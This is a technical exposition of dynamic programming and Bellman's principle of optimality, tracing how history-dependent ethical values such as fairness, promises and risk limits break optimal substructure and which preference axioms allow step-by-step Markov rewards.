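# Optimal substructure and its breakdown under history-dependent ethical values

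## Plans, sub-plans and values that depend on the past

Sequential decision-making is the study of choices made one after another, where each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. The usual way to solve such a problem is to split it into shorter problems, solve those, and combine the answers. This works if the problem has *optimal substructure*, meaning that one can build an optimal plan from optimal solutions to its sub-problems. For example, if the shortest driving route from Seattle to Los Angeles passes through Portland, then the rest of it is also the shortest route from Portland to Los Angeles. Air fares often lack this property because airlines do not usually price a through ticket as the sum of its legs. The cheapest ticket for the whole trip may therefore include a flight that costs more than the alternatives when bought separately.

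Some ethical values also lack optimal substructure. What a fair person should do today can depend on who received what last month, which a description of today's situation may leave out.

### A weekend with two outings

A parent has Saturday and Sunday afternoon free and can take one child out each day. Ada wants to go climbing and Ben wants to go to the cinema. The parent is rested on Saturday. Climbing on Saturday leaves the parent tired on Sunday with probability one half, while the cinema never does. The numbers below measure the enjoyment from each outing.

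| Situation | Climbing with Ada | Cinema with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, rested | 8 | 7 |
| Sunday, rested | 8 | 7 |
| Sunday, tired | 2 | 4 |

A decision tree can represent this problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a tree consists of choice points whose branches stand for the available options. Some branches lead to further choice points, often after a chance event. The parent's tree has one choice point on Saturday and three on Sunday: rested after climbing, tired after climbing, and rested after the cinema.

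Each choice point has its own *history*, the full sequence of situations and acts up to that moment. A planner usually bases the next choice on a *state*, a description of the present situation that may leave out parts of the history. Here the state is the day and the parent's energy. Two of the three Sunday histories therefore end in the same state, "Sunday, rested", although Ada had the outing in one and Ben had it in the other.

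A *plan* is a rule for what to do at every decision point that may arise. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, researchers call it a policy. A *sub-plan* is the part of a plan that applies from some later decision point onward. If the parent considers only the current state, there are three states with two possible acts in each, so there are eight possible plans. If the parent can also consider the history, there are four decision points and sixteen possible plans. The extra eight treat the two kinds of rested Sunday differently.

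The example is a small *Markov decision process*, a model in which the present state and act fix the probabilities of the next state, and usually the reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define the version with a fixed end in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by its states, acts, number of steps, and the transition probabilities and rewards at each step. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run. In problems without a fixed end, theorists usually multiply each reward by a discount factor below one for every step of delay, which keeps the total finite. The *value function* of a plan gives, for each state and step, the total reward expected from following the plan from there to the end.

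Finding the parent's best plan starts with Sunday. A rested parent does best by going climbing, which is worth 8, and a tired one by going to the cinema, which is worth 4. Climbing on Saturday is worth 8, plus an average of 6 on Sunday (halfway between 8 and 4), for a total of 14. The cinema on Saturday is worth 7, plus a certain 8 on Sunday, for a total of 15. The parent should therefore take Ben to the cinema on Saturday and Ada climbing on Sunday, even though climbing is the more enjoyable outing for Saturday alone. This procedure, called *backward induction*, solves the last decisions first and uses their values to solve the earlier ones.

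### Bellman's principle of optimality

The general theory of this procedure is called dynamic programming, and its founding statement is the mathematician Richard Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a 1953 address published in 1954. Bellman began with what he called the classical approach, which is to list every feasible policy, compute the return from each and choose the policy with the largest. He thought this reasonable but often impractical, because it requires too much information. Someone in the middle of a long process only needs to know, at each stage, what to do in the current state, not the complete sequence of future decisions.

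Bellman drew the *principle of optimality* from this. He wrote that, whatever the initial state and initial decisions, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state" that results from those initial decisions. Two years later, in *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1956) gave the version that later authors usually repeat, which has a single initial decision instead of several. In the weekend example, the principle requires the parent's Sunday sub-plan to be the best one for the state the parent is in after Saturday.

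The principle leads directly to an equation. Write $H$ for the number of steps, $r_h(s,a)$ for the reward from act $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $V_h(s)$ for the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$ at step $h$ onward. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, the finite-horizon Bellman equation has two parts:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right]$$

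$$V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states weighted by their probabilities, and $V_{H+1}$ is zero because nothing follows the last step. $Q_h(s,a)$ is the value of taking act $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. For the parent, $V_2$ is 8 when rested and 4 when tired, and $Q_1$ is 14 for climbing and 15 for the cinema. A process of this kind always has at least one plan that is best from every state at every step and involves no randomising. A planner who follows such a plan has no reason to revise the rest of it, whichever states occur.

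Backward induction greatly reduces the work. With three acts available at each of ten steps, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences of acts. Backward induction compares only the three acts for each state at each step, so with twenty possible states it evaluates at most 600 acts. When chance plays a part, a fixed sequence of acts is no longer good enough, and the classical approach has to compare rules that specify an act for every state at every step. With twenty states and ten steps there are $3^{200}$ such rules, a number with 96 digits, while backward induction still needs at most 600 evaluations. Bellman described the gain in terms of dimensions: two decisions at each of ten stages make a problem in twenty variables, and deciding only what to do in the current situation reduces it to two at a time.

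### What the state has to contain

All of this rests on an assumption about the state. Bellman supposed that a set of state variables fully describes the system at any time. In the 1954 paper he also took the aim to be the maximisation of some function of the *final* state. There are no separate rewards along the way in his basic equation, which reads

$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p)),$$

where $p$ is the present state, $N$ is the number of stages left and $T_k(p)$ is the state to which decision $k$ leads. If something that happened in the third stage was to matter at the end, the final state had to contain a trace of it. The principle of optimality is therefore a claim about a value *together with* a state description. It can hold for one description and fail for another, with the same value and the same events.

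Martin Puterman, who wrote a standard textbook on Markov decision processes, gives an example in which a traveller crossing a road network wants to minimise the second-highest road cost on the path instead of the sum. Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the destination, one over roads costing 4 and 4, the other over roads costing 7 and 2. A traveller who reached the junction by a road costing 10 should take the first route, which makes the second-highest cost 4 rather than 7. A traveller who reached it by a road costing 1 should take the second, which makes the second-highest cost 2 rather than 4. The best sub-plan from the junction therefore depends on how the traveller got there.

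Puterman concluded that Bellman's equation no longer works for this objective. In *State variables*, the operations researcher Warren Powell objects that the only fault is in the choice of state. If the state includes the two highest costs so far as well as the traveller's location, the equation works again. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell (2020) defines a state as all the information necessary and sufficient to compute rewards, constraints and transitions. On this definition, if tomorrow's price depends on the prices of the last three days, all three belong to the state, and it is a mistake to call the older two "history".

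The two positions are compatible, because Puterman's holds when the state is the junction and Powell's holds when the state includes the costs. But Powell's definition stipulates that the past never matters beyond the state, which can hide the difference between using a state to predict what will happen next and using it to evaluate what happens. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, separates these two uses. He points out that a physical state may be perfectly adequate for prediction while the decision maker's preferences still depend on the entire history. He therefore defines preferences relative to a specified system of states and histories, with a separate ranking of the possible continuations for each history.

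In the example of the parent's weekend, the state "Sunday, rested" is enough to predict how much either outing will please. A parent who wants the children to take turns also needs to know who went out on Saturday. A *history-dependent* or *non-Markovian* value is a standard of evaluation under which the ranking of continuations can differ between two histories that end in the same state. Its opposite is *memorylessness*, the condition that the ranking of continuations from a state does not depend on how that state was reached.

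An obvious remedy is *state augmentation*, which adds a record of the relevant past facts to the state so that the value no longer depends on anything outside it. In the example, one extra entry for Saturday's child would be enough. How much computation this adds depends on how much of the past is relevant. At the extreme, the state is the whole history. In the problem with three acts and ten steps, ignoring chance, there is one history at the first step, three at the second, nine at the third, and 29,524 over all ten. Backward induction still gives the right answer, but with three acts to evaluate at each history it takes 88,572 evaluations, more than the 59,049 sequences that the planner could have listed instead.

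### What happened and what might have happened

A value can also depend on events that did not take place. Suppose that the parent can provide only one outing, and compare two parents in this position. Each tosses a coin, sees heads, and takes Ada. The first parent would have taken Ben on tails, while the second would have taken Ada either way. The same events happen in both cases, but only the first parent gave Ben a chance. Someone who thinks this matters needs to know what each parent planned to do on tails, because even a complete record of what happened would not distinguish the two cases.

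The economist Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, distinguishes past decisions, which one must have taken to reach the present point, from counterfactual decisions, which would have come up if chance had gone another way. Under expected utility, the standard theory that weights the value of each outcome by its probability, a planner can ignore the counterfactual branches because what happens on one branch adds the same amount to the total whatever happens on the others. Wakker attributes the success of Bellman's technique to this independence. Without it, today's best choice can depend on everything that might have happened earlier but did not. In a coin toss, for example, the best choice after heads depends on the plan for tails and vice versa, so one cannot solve either problem alone.

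Such dependence also appears outside ethics. Many people feel that ending up with nothing is worse if they turned down a guaranteed 2,400 dollars than if the alternative would probably have left them with nothing as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this pattern as a challenge to expected utility theory and reports a common reply, which is to include the regret in the description of the outcome. The two ways of ending up with nothing then count as different outcomes, and the conflict with the theory disappears. The same entry warns that this reply could be used to explain away any violation of the theory. The same worry applies to states. A planner who may put anything into the state can make any value fit, so the question is which additions are justified.

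Values that depend on more than one branch can also make it harder to maintain *dynamic consistency*, the property that an agent, on reaching a later point, still prefers the sub-plan it chose at the start. A parent who planned to let the coin decide may see heads and wonder why the unrealised tails should still matter. The parent's values need not have changed, unlike those of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants. The parent's plan is harder to keep because, after the toss, the parent may no longer consider the branch that didn't happen.

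Three ethical values raise different combinations of these difficulties. Fairness across time depends on what each person has already received and, on some accounts, on the chances each person had. A promise matters now because someone made it earlier, perhaps in circumstances that have left no other trace. Limits on total risk concern the risks a person has already taken or imposed, including those that caused no harm and may have left the present state looking the same as it would have without them.

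## When optimal sub-plans combine into an optimal plan

*Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems* (Furukawa and Iwamoto, 1976) points out that Bellman did not justify the principle of optimality in a precise mathematical form. This left it unclear which objectives the principle covers. Operations researchers began to supply the missing conditions in the 1960s. *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (Mitten, 1964) treated a long process as a composition of shorter ones and gave simple sufficient conditions on the function that combines their returns. The standard conditions are *separability* and *monotonicity*.

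### The two conditions and the exchange proof

An objective is separable if the value of a whole plan is a function of the first step and the value of the rest. It is monotone if a better rest never makes the whole worse. Write $s$ for the present state, $a$ for the first act and $v$ for the value of the rest. Separability means that some function $g(s,a,v)$ gives the value of the whole, and monotonicity means that

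$$v \le v' \quad\text{implies}\quad g(s,a,v) \le g(s,a,v').$$

When rewards are added, $g(s,a,v)$ is $r(s,a) + v$, which meets both conditions. Many objectives that are not sums also meet them. Furukawa and Iwamoto's list includes several multiplicative and exponential forms and, for deterministic problems, the maximum and the minimum. In every case, the state reached must determine which continuations are available and what each is worth on its own.

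An exchange of sub-plans shows that these conditions are enough. Take an optimal plan that begins with act $a$ and leads to state $s'$. Its rest is worth $v$, and the best rest available from $s'$ is worth $v^*$, which is at least $v$. Now replace the old rest with the best one and leave the first act alone. By separability the new plan is worth $g(s,a,v^*)$, and by monotonicity this is at least $g(s,a,v)$. Since no plan is worth more than an optimal one, the new plan is optimal too. There is therefore always an optimal plan whose rest is optimal for the state reached, and a planner can ignore all other continuations when comparing first acts:

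$$V(s) = \max_a\, g(s,a,V(s')).$$

Repeating the argument backwards from the last step produces a plan that is optimal from every state. Denardo (1966) proved in *Elements of sequential decision processes* that such a plan exists for every process that satisfies monotonicity.

The exchange argument gives a stronger result if monotonicity is strict, meaning that improving the rest of a plan always improves the whole. If the rest of an optimal plan were not itself optimal, replacing it with the best one would produce a plan better than the optimal plan, which is impossible. The rest of *every* optimal plan is therefore optimal. Furukawa and Iwamoto prove both results and identify Bellman's principle with the strict version. Under ordinary monotonicity they obtain only a "weak principle of optimality", in which replacing the rest of an optimal plan with the best one leaves the total unchanged.

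The proof assumes that there is a best way to complete the plan, as there is with finitely many acts and steps. Suppose instead that the rest of the plan can be worth any amount below 1 but never 1 itself, and that the whole plan is worth 1 if the rest reaches 1 and 0 otherwise. This objective is monotone and every actual plan is worth 0, but the equation gives 1 if the limit of 1 is used as the value of the rest. Furukawa and Iwamoto rule out such jumps by requiring that a small gain in the value of the rest raise the value of the whole by at most a fixed multiple of that gain.

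### Three ways to value a route

A traveller drives along one road to a junction and then takes either road X or road Y to the destination. The table compares three ways of valuing the route.

| Objective | First road | X | Y | Whole route with X | Whole route with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost (lower is better) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Lowest weight limit in tonnes (higher is better) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
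| Last digit of the added cost (lower is better) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

When costs are added together, the principle holds in its strict form. X costs 1 less than Y, whatever the first road cost.

The weight limit is a bottleneck value, because the weakest bridge on the route determines how heavy a van can be. Y is the better road from the junction, but the first road limits the van to 2 tonnes, so both routes are optimal, since min(2, 3) = min(2, 5) = 2. An optimal plan may therefore contain a non-optimal tail. Backward induction still finds the optimal plan with Y, because a higher limit on the rest of the route never lowers the limit on the whole route, but it misses the other optimal plan. Someone who judges a policy by its worst-off generation has a value of this form. If the first generation is at level 2 whatever happens, that person would rank leaving the next generation at 3 and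 leaving it at 5 equally.

Monotonicity fails outright when only the last digit of the total cost counts (cost modulo 10). The objective is still separable, because the first road and the last digit of the rest determine the last digit of the total. But raising the cost of the rest from 5 to 6 lowers the result from 9 to 0. A planner who works backwards picks X at the junction and ends with 9, although 0 was available. Ethical standards that aim for a match rather than for more of something can also violate monotonicity. If Ada has had four outings, equality improves when Ben's outings rise from three to four but worsens when they rise from four to five.

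Planning step by step also works when the total value reliably *decreases* as the value of the rest increases. Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, showed that the planner then only has to alternate between maximising and minimising. To maximise $x/(y/z)$, for example, the planner minimises $y/z$, which requires maximising $z$. If $x$ can be 1 or 5, $y$ 4 or 6, and $z$ 2 or 3, the planner picks 3 for $z$, then 4 for $y$, then 5 for $x$, for a total of 3.75. This works because the planner knows in advance whether to maximise or minimise at each step. The last digit has no such fixed direction: after a first road costing 4, increasing the rest from 5 to 6 lowers the last digit from 9 to 0, but increasing it from 6 to 7 raises the digit to 1.

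### Sub-problems that interfere with each other

Optimal sub-plans can also fail to combine when the objective is an ordinary sum. Suppose four towns, North, East, South and West, lie in that order on a ring road, with one unit of distance between neighbours. A tourist wants the longest drive from North to South that visits no town twice, known in computer science as the longest simple path. One answer is North, East, South, with a length of 2. But the longest such drive from East to South is East, North, West, South, with a length of 3. The tourist cannot use it after starting in North, because it would visit North twice.

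Distances add up here, so a longer remainder would always make the whole trip longer. But because repeat visits are banned, the first part of the trip changes which continuations are available, and the state "in East" doesn't include the places already visited. Shortest routes avoid this problem because, with positive distances, a loop only makes the trip longer, so the ban never affects them.

Adding the set of visited towns to the state makes the method work again, but with twenty towns and a fixed start, it increases the number of states from twenty to nearly five million, one for each combination of current town and visited towns. A rule against asking the same volunteer twice for a sacrifice has the same structure, because each request removes an option from all later plans.

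### Averages over chance events

When chance plays a part, the planner usually maximises an average. Furukawa and Iwamoto therefore also require that combining the first step with each possible continuation and then averaging give the same result as averaging the continuations first and then combining. Sums meet this condition, but the bottleneck does not, even though it is monotone for each outcome taken separately.

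Suppose the first road has a limit of 3 tonnes, X has a limit of 2.5 tonnes, and Y has a limit of 1 or 5 tonnes with equal probability. From the junction onward, Y is better, with an average limit of 3 tonnes. But over the whole route, Y allows 1 or 3 tonnes, an average of 2, so X is better. If the first road had a limit of 10 tonnes, Y would be better over the whole route too. The best tail now depends on the road already travelled, so a planner who considers only the roads after the junction can choose a worse plan, rather than just miss an equally good one.

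### The dispute over what the principle claims

Several papers give counterexamples to Bellman's principle, and others defend it. Much of the disagreement comes from different readings of his statement of it. Kamihigashi's *On the Principle of Optimality for Nonstationary Deterministic Dynamic Programming* (2007) distinguishes Bellman's original statement, which concerns the remaining decisions of an optimal policy, from the claim that the value functions satisfy the Bellman equation. Economists often use the same name for both.

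When rewards are added over time and nothing is random, Kamihigashi finds that the equation holds exactly when its right-hand side is defined. It is undefined if, for example, one option gives a reward of minus infinity at first and then 1 in every later period, because the planner would have to add minus infinity and plus infinity. This restriction is mild. The more serious doubts concern objectives that are not sums over time, and Kamihigashi lists Morin's *Monotonicity and the principle of optimality* (1982) and Sniedovich's *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality* (1986) among the works that raised them.

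A different problem is that an optimal plan can contain a bad decision for a state it never reaches. In the example of the parent's weekend, the best plan was the cinema on Saturday and climbing on Sunday, with the cinema again if the parent was tired. Changing that plan to prescribe climbing on Sunday even if the parent is tired leaves its value at 15, because the parent is never tired after a Saturday at the cinema. Both plans are therefore optimal from Saturday, even though climbing would be the wrong choice for a tired parent.

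Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gave a sharper version, in which a plan prescribes a foolish act in a state that the process can reach, but only with probability zero. Suppose a train is equally likely to arrive at any instant within an hour. A traveller who plans sensibly for every instant except exactly half past, when he plans to throw away his ticket, has the same expected return as one who plans sensibly throughout. His plan is therefore optimal from the start, even though the rest of it is not optimal if the train arrives at exactly half past. Hinderer's weaker definition of optimality restores the principle. Another common repair is to require only that the remaining decisions be optimal with probability one. Porteus advised relying on the optimality equation or the optimality criterion instead of the principle.

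Sniedovich defended Bellman, arguing that later authors had misunderstood the principle because they overlooked special features of the model Bellman stated it for. In Bellman's 1954 model, the return depends only on the final state. With such a return, the bottleneck example is no longer a counterexample, because the state at the junction must include the lowest limit so far. From that state, X and Y both lead to a final value of 2, so both tails are optimal. In the last-digit example, Y is the better road once the state includes the 4 already spent. This defence enlarges the state, as Powell's reply to Puterman does.

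### When optimising and restricting give the same answer

So far, plans have been ranked by a single number, but an agent facing uncertainty may have no probabilities to average with, or may regard some options as incomparable. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) covers these cases as well. It represents each plan in a decision tree by a *gamble*, which assigns a result to every way the world might turn out. A *choice function* takes a set of gambles, together with what the agent has learned, and selects the acceptable ones, always at least one and possibly several. Maximising expected utility is one example of a choice function.

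Huntley and Troffaes ask when the solution to part of a decision tree is independent of the larger tree, a property they call *subtree perfectness* after the economist Reinhard Selten's subgame perfectness in game theory. In their example, a person can take scones or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream, and prefers to decline the scones and have ice cream. This solution is subtree perfect if the person would also choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream. It is not subtree perfect if the person would then choose cake or be indifferent between the two.

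In simplified notation, let $\mathrm{Best}(T)$ be the set of acceptable plans for tree $T$, and let $T_N$ be the part of the tree from point $N$ onward. Subtree perfectness is the equation

$$\mathrm{Best}(T)\big|_N = \mathrm{Best}(T_N)$$

for every point $N$ that at least one acceptable plan reaches. To obtain the left-hand side, one optimises over the whole tree and keeps what the acceptable plans prescribe from $N$ onward. To obtain the right-hand side, one discards everything outside $T_N$ and optimises there. The order of optimising and restricting makes no difference.

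Huntley and Troffaes prove that this holds for every consistent tree, meaning one without impossible branches, if and only if the choice function has three properties:

- **Conditioning.** If two gambles give the same results in every case that is still possible, and one of them is acceptable, so is the other. They regard this as a technical detail that most choice functions satisfy.
- **Intersection.** When some options disappear but at least one acceptable option remains, the acceptable options are exactly the old ones that are still there. If tea and coffee are acceptable out of tea, coffee and water, then only tea is acceptable out of tea and water. This is equivalent to ranking all options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and choosing from the top.
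- **Mixture.** Suppose that several options differ only in what happens if it rains and share one result if it stays dry. The acceptable ones must be exactly those that would be acceptable after learning that it will rain, whatever the shared result is.

The proof that these properties suffice works backward from the ends of the tree, like backward induction. At a chance event, the mixture and intersection properties together allow the agent to optimise each branch separately. At a decision, the intersection property ensures that the acceptable plans are the acceptable continuations of the branches worth taking. The conditioning property is needed to pass from gambles back to plans, since different plans can produce the same gamble.

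The payoffs in these trees come at the ends of the paths, so they can depend on everything that happened along the way. The bottleneck therefore causes no violation. A path with limits of 2 and 3 tonnes ends in the result 2. The remaining violations come from values that depend on options the agent did not take or chance events that did not occur. For example, a parent who wants both children to have a chance violates the mixture property if the results record only who goes out. On heads, this parent would rather take Ada if Ben would go on tails, but would rather take Ben if Ada would go on tails.

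### Backward induction without subtree perfectness

Subtree perfectness is sufficient but not necessary for backward induction. Huntley and Troffaes show this with pointwise dominance, a rule that rejects an option only if another is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. The following example has the same structure as theirs. An organiser can book a hall today, or wait until tomorrow and then choose between the same hall at a higher price and a garden. The weather will still be unknown tomorrow.

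| Option | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, booked today | 4 | 4 |
| Hall, booked tomorrow | 3 | 3 |
| Garden, booked tomorrow | 1 | 6 |

When tomorrow's choice is considered by itself, both the hall and the garden are acceptable, because each is better in one kind of weather. In the whole problem, booking the hall today dominates booking it tomorrow, so the acceptable plans are to book the hall today or the garden tomorrow. Restricting these plans to tomorrow's choice leaves only the garden. Subtree perfectness fails because this differs from the answer when tomorrow's choice is considered by itself.

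Backward induction still succeeds. The organiser solves tomorrow's choice first and keeps both options. After adding the option of booking today, the organiser discards the late booking of the hall and is left with the same two plans as before. The procedure fails only if it discards an option too early, so keeping a surplus option temporarily does no harm.

The exact conditions for backward induction are therefore weaker. Removing unacceptable options must not change which of the others are acceptable, and an option that is acceptable in a large set must remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. The mixture property only has to hold in one direction, so that whatever is acceptable as part of the whole is also acceptable on its own branch. The conditioning property is also slightly weaker. Under these conditions, every acceptable plan has acceptable sub-plans, but an acceptable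 sub-plan need not belong to any acceptable plan.

Subtree perfectness requires a complete ranking, but backward induction does not, which matters for anyone who doubts that all values fit on one scale. For example, an agent with several plausible probability distributions may accept every plan that has the highest expected value under at least one of them. This rule gives no complete ranking, yet backward induction works for it. Similarly, Henig (1985) showed in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming with Returns in Partially Ordered Sets* that when returns are only partly comparable, Bellman's principle holds for the returns that no other return beats. Finding these takes much more effort than finding a single greatest return, because the planner has to carry a set of candidates from stage to stage.

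Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise careful thought before abandoning it. They are less sure about backward induction and leave open whether it has any justification beyond convenience.

### Hammond's consequentialist argument

The economist Peter Hammond had reached very similar conditions in 1988. He started with behaviour in decision trees and asked what preferences it reveals, whereas Huntley and Troffaes start with a choice function and ask how it performs in trees. Hammond's argument has two main premises. The first, consistency, is that an agent behaves the same way in part of a tree whether that part stands alone or belongs to a larger tree. The second, consequentialism, is that two trees offering the same possible consequences lead to the same chosen consequences.

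Hammond used these premises to derive a complete ranking of consequences and the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers one lottery to another keeps that preference when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportions. A version of the *sure-thing principle* extends the idea to events without known probabilities. If continuity is also assumed, the agent must maximise expected utility. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond hoped to settle much of the controversy over these axioms by appealing to a consequentialism that almost nobody questioned.

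*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) recasts the argument in terms of foreseeable mistakes. It uses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. He is tempted to add a radio, which raises the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. His decision about the radio depended on the larger purchase. In this version of the argument, preferences can support behaviour that avoids all such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict sure-thing principle.

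The theorem excludes chance events of probability zero, for a reason close to Porteus's problem. Suppose a tree leads to a fixed result with probability one and to a choice between $x$ and $y$ with probability zero. The overall lottery is the same either way, so a consequentialist must treat both plans as acceptable. Consistency then makes $x$ and $y$ both acceptable when the agent faces only that choice. Since $x$ and $y$ could be anything, the agent would be indifferent between all consequences. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond acknowledges that the 1988 work could not treat such events satisfactorily, and replaces zero probabilities with positive but infinitely small ones.

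Hammond's conclusion is about maximising expected utility over whole consequences. The utility of a whole consequence splits into a separate reward for each step only under further conditions. Not everyone has accepted Hammond's premises either. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen both defended agents who violate subtree perfectness but remain dynamically consistent.

The strength of the argument against a fair-minded parent depends on what counts as a consequence. If the consequence is only that Ada goes out, or that Ben does, a parent who cares about the coin toss breaks Hammond's rules. The parent might reply that "Ada goes out after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "Ada goes out because the parent chose her". Hammond's theorem assumes an unrestricted range of decision trees, in which any consequence can stand at the end of any path, so some trees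 would have to end in "Ada goes out after a fair toss" without containing a toss. A parent who describes outcomes this way can therefore reject that assumption, and without it the derivation of expected utility is not valid as it stands.

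## Which preferences can be written as step-by-step rewards

Hammond's argument concerns the utility of whole consequences. Reinforcement learning usually makes the more specific assumption that the agent receives a separate reward at each step and maximises the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that this captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. The version that matters for planning concerns *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest step. If Markov rewards could express every goal, backward induction would work for every goal, including ethical ones.

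### Rewards that depend on the whole history

To find out which goals rewards can express, theorists start with preferences. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) consider an agent who ranks lotteries over whole histories and satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms. One is the independence axiom, which also appears in Hammond's argument. The agent must also be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and rank them without cycles (transitivity). Finally, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

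The axioms do not restrict how the utilities of different histories relate to each other. Suppose the parent in the weekend example is never tired, so climbing with Ada is always worth 8 and the cinema with Ben is always worth 7. The parent also wants the children to take turns, and subtracts 3 if the same child goes out on both days. Taking turns in either order has a utility of 15, taking Ada twice 13, and taking Ben twice 11. These preferences satisfy all four axioms.

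Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that one can convert any such utility function into rewards. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. The rewards over a whole run add up to the utility of the run because the intermediate terms cancel. For the parent, they are as follows.

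| History so far | Reward for taking Ada | Reward for taking Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No outing yet | 8 | 7 |
| Ada went on Saturday | 5 | 7 |
| Ben went on Saturday | 8 | 4 |

Taking Ada twice, for example, gives 8 + 5 = 13. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true if rewards may depend on the full history. But the reward for taking Ada on Sunday is 5 or 8, depending on what happened on Saturday. In general, an agent must remember the entire past to compute such rewards.

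In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) doubts that preferences over histories should satisfy independence, because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened instead. He therefore defines preferences over *prospects*, which pair a starting state with a policy. Unlike a history, a prospect includes what the agent would have done if chance events had turned out differently.

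### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain more manageable rewards by adding the memorylessness axiom. Let $\tau$ be any path that ends in state $s$, and let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries over what happens from $s$ onward. Writing $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as", the axiom is

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four if and only if each transition $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ such that

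$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is now the path that follows $t$, and the empty path has a utility of zero.

For a transition $t$ into some state, the proof compares two utilities for each lottery $L$ from that state. The first, $u(L)$, is the utility of $L$ alone, and the second, $u(t \cdot L)$, is the utility of $L$ with $t$ in front. Under memorylessness, both rank the lotteries in the same order. Two expected-utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so $u(t \cdot L)$ must equal a constant plus $u(L)$ times a positive factor. The constant is the reward, and the factor is the multiplier.

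Applying the formula repeatedly gives a three-step history the utility $r_1 + m_1 r_2 + m_1 m_2 r_3$. Since every multiplier is positive, improving the rest of a plan always improves the whole, which is the strict form of monotonicity. So an agent with these preferences can follow an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the utilities of infinite histories converge.

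For example, suppose someone values each unit of a good half as much as the one before, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Units already received reduce the value of everything that follows by the same proportion, so they don't change how the person ranks later options, including gambles. This preference is memoryless, and each step that brings a unit has a reward of 1/2 and a multiplier of 1/2. Three units are worth 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 7/8.

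### Additivity and temporal indifference

In this example the rewards do not simply add up, because the multiplier is not 1. For an ordinary sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need the stronger *additivity* axiom. It requires that the earlier path make no difference even when the comparison is part of a larger gamble whose other outcomes may also differ. Take two lotteries $L$ and $M$ from a state $s$, two further lotteries $N$ and $K$, and a probability $p$. The comparison

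$$(1-p)N + p(\tau \cdot L) \succsim (1-p)K + p(\tau \cdot M)$$

must then hold either for every path $\tau$ that ends in $s$ or for none of them.

The person who values each unit half as much as the last violates additivity. Suppose a fair coin decides between two outcomes. The "even" option gives one unit on heads and one on tails, while the "lopsided" option gives nothing on heads and three units on tails. The even option is better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.4375. Adding one earlier unit to the heads branch of both options raises the even option to 0.625 and the lopsided one to 0.6875, so the lopsided option becomes better. The preference reverses because the earlier unit makes a further unit on heads less valuable, while the value of units on tails stays the same.

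Under additivity, every multiplier is 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. A stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, makes utility depend only on the first and last states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this axiom suits chess, where only the final result counts, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance.

Bowling and colleagues replace these conditions with a single axiom that also covers discounting. They assign each transition $t$ a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Their *temporal indifference* axiom requires that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories, the agent be indifferent between

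$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, a fair coin decides between two futures, and the agent does not care which of them comes with the extra step $t$ in front. In terms of utility, the axiom means that putting $t$ first multiplies every difference by $\gamma(t)$:

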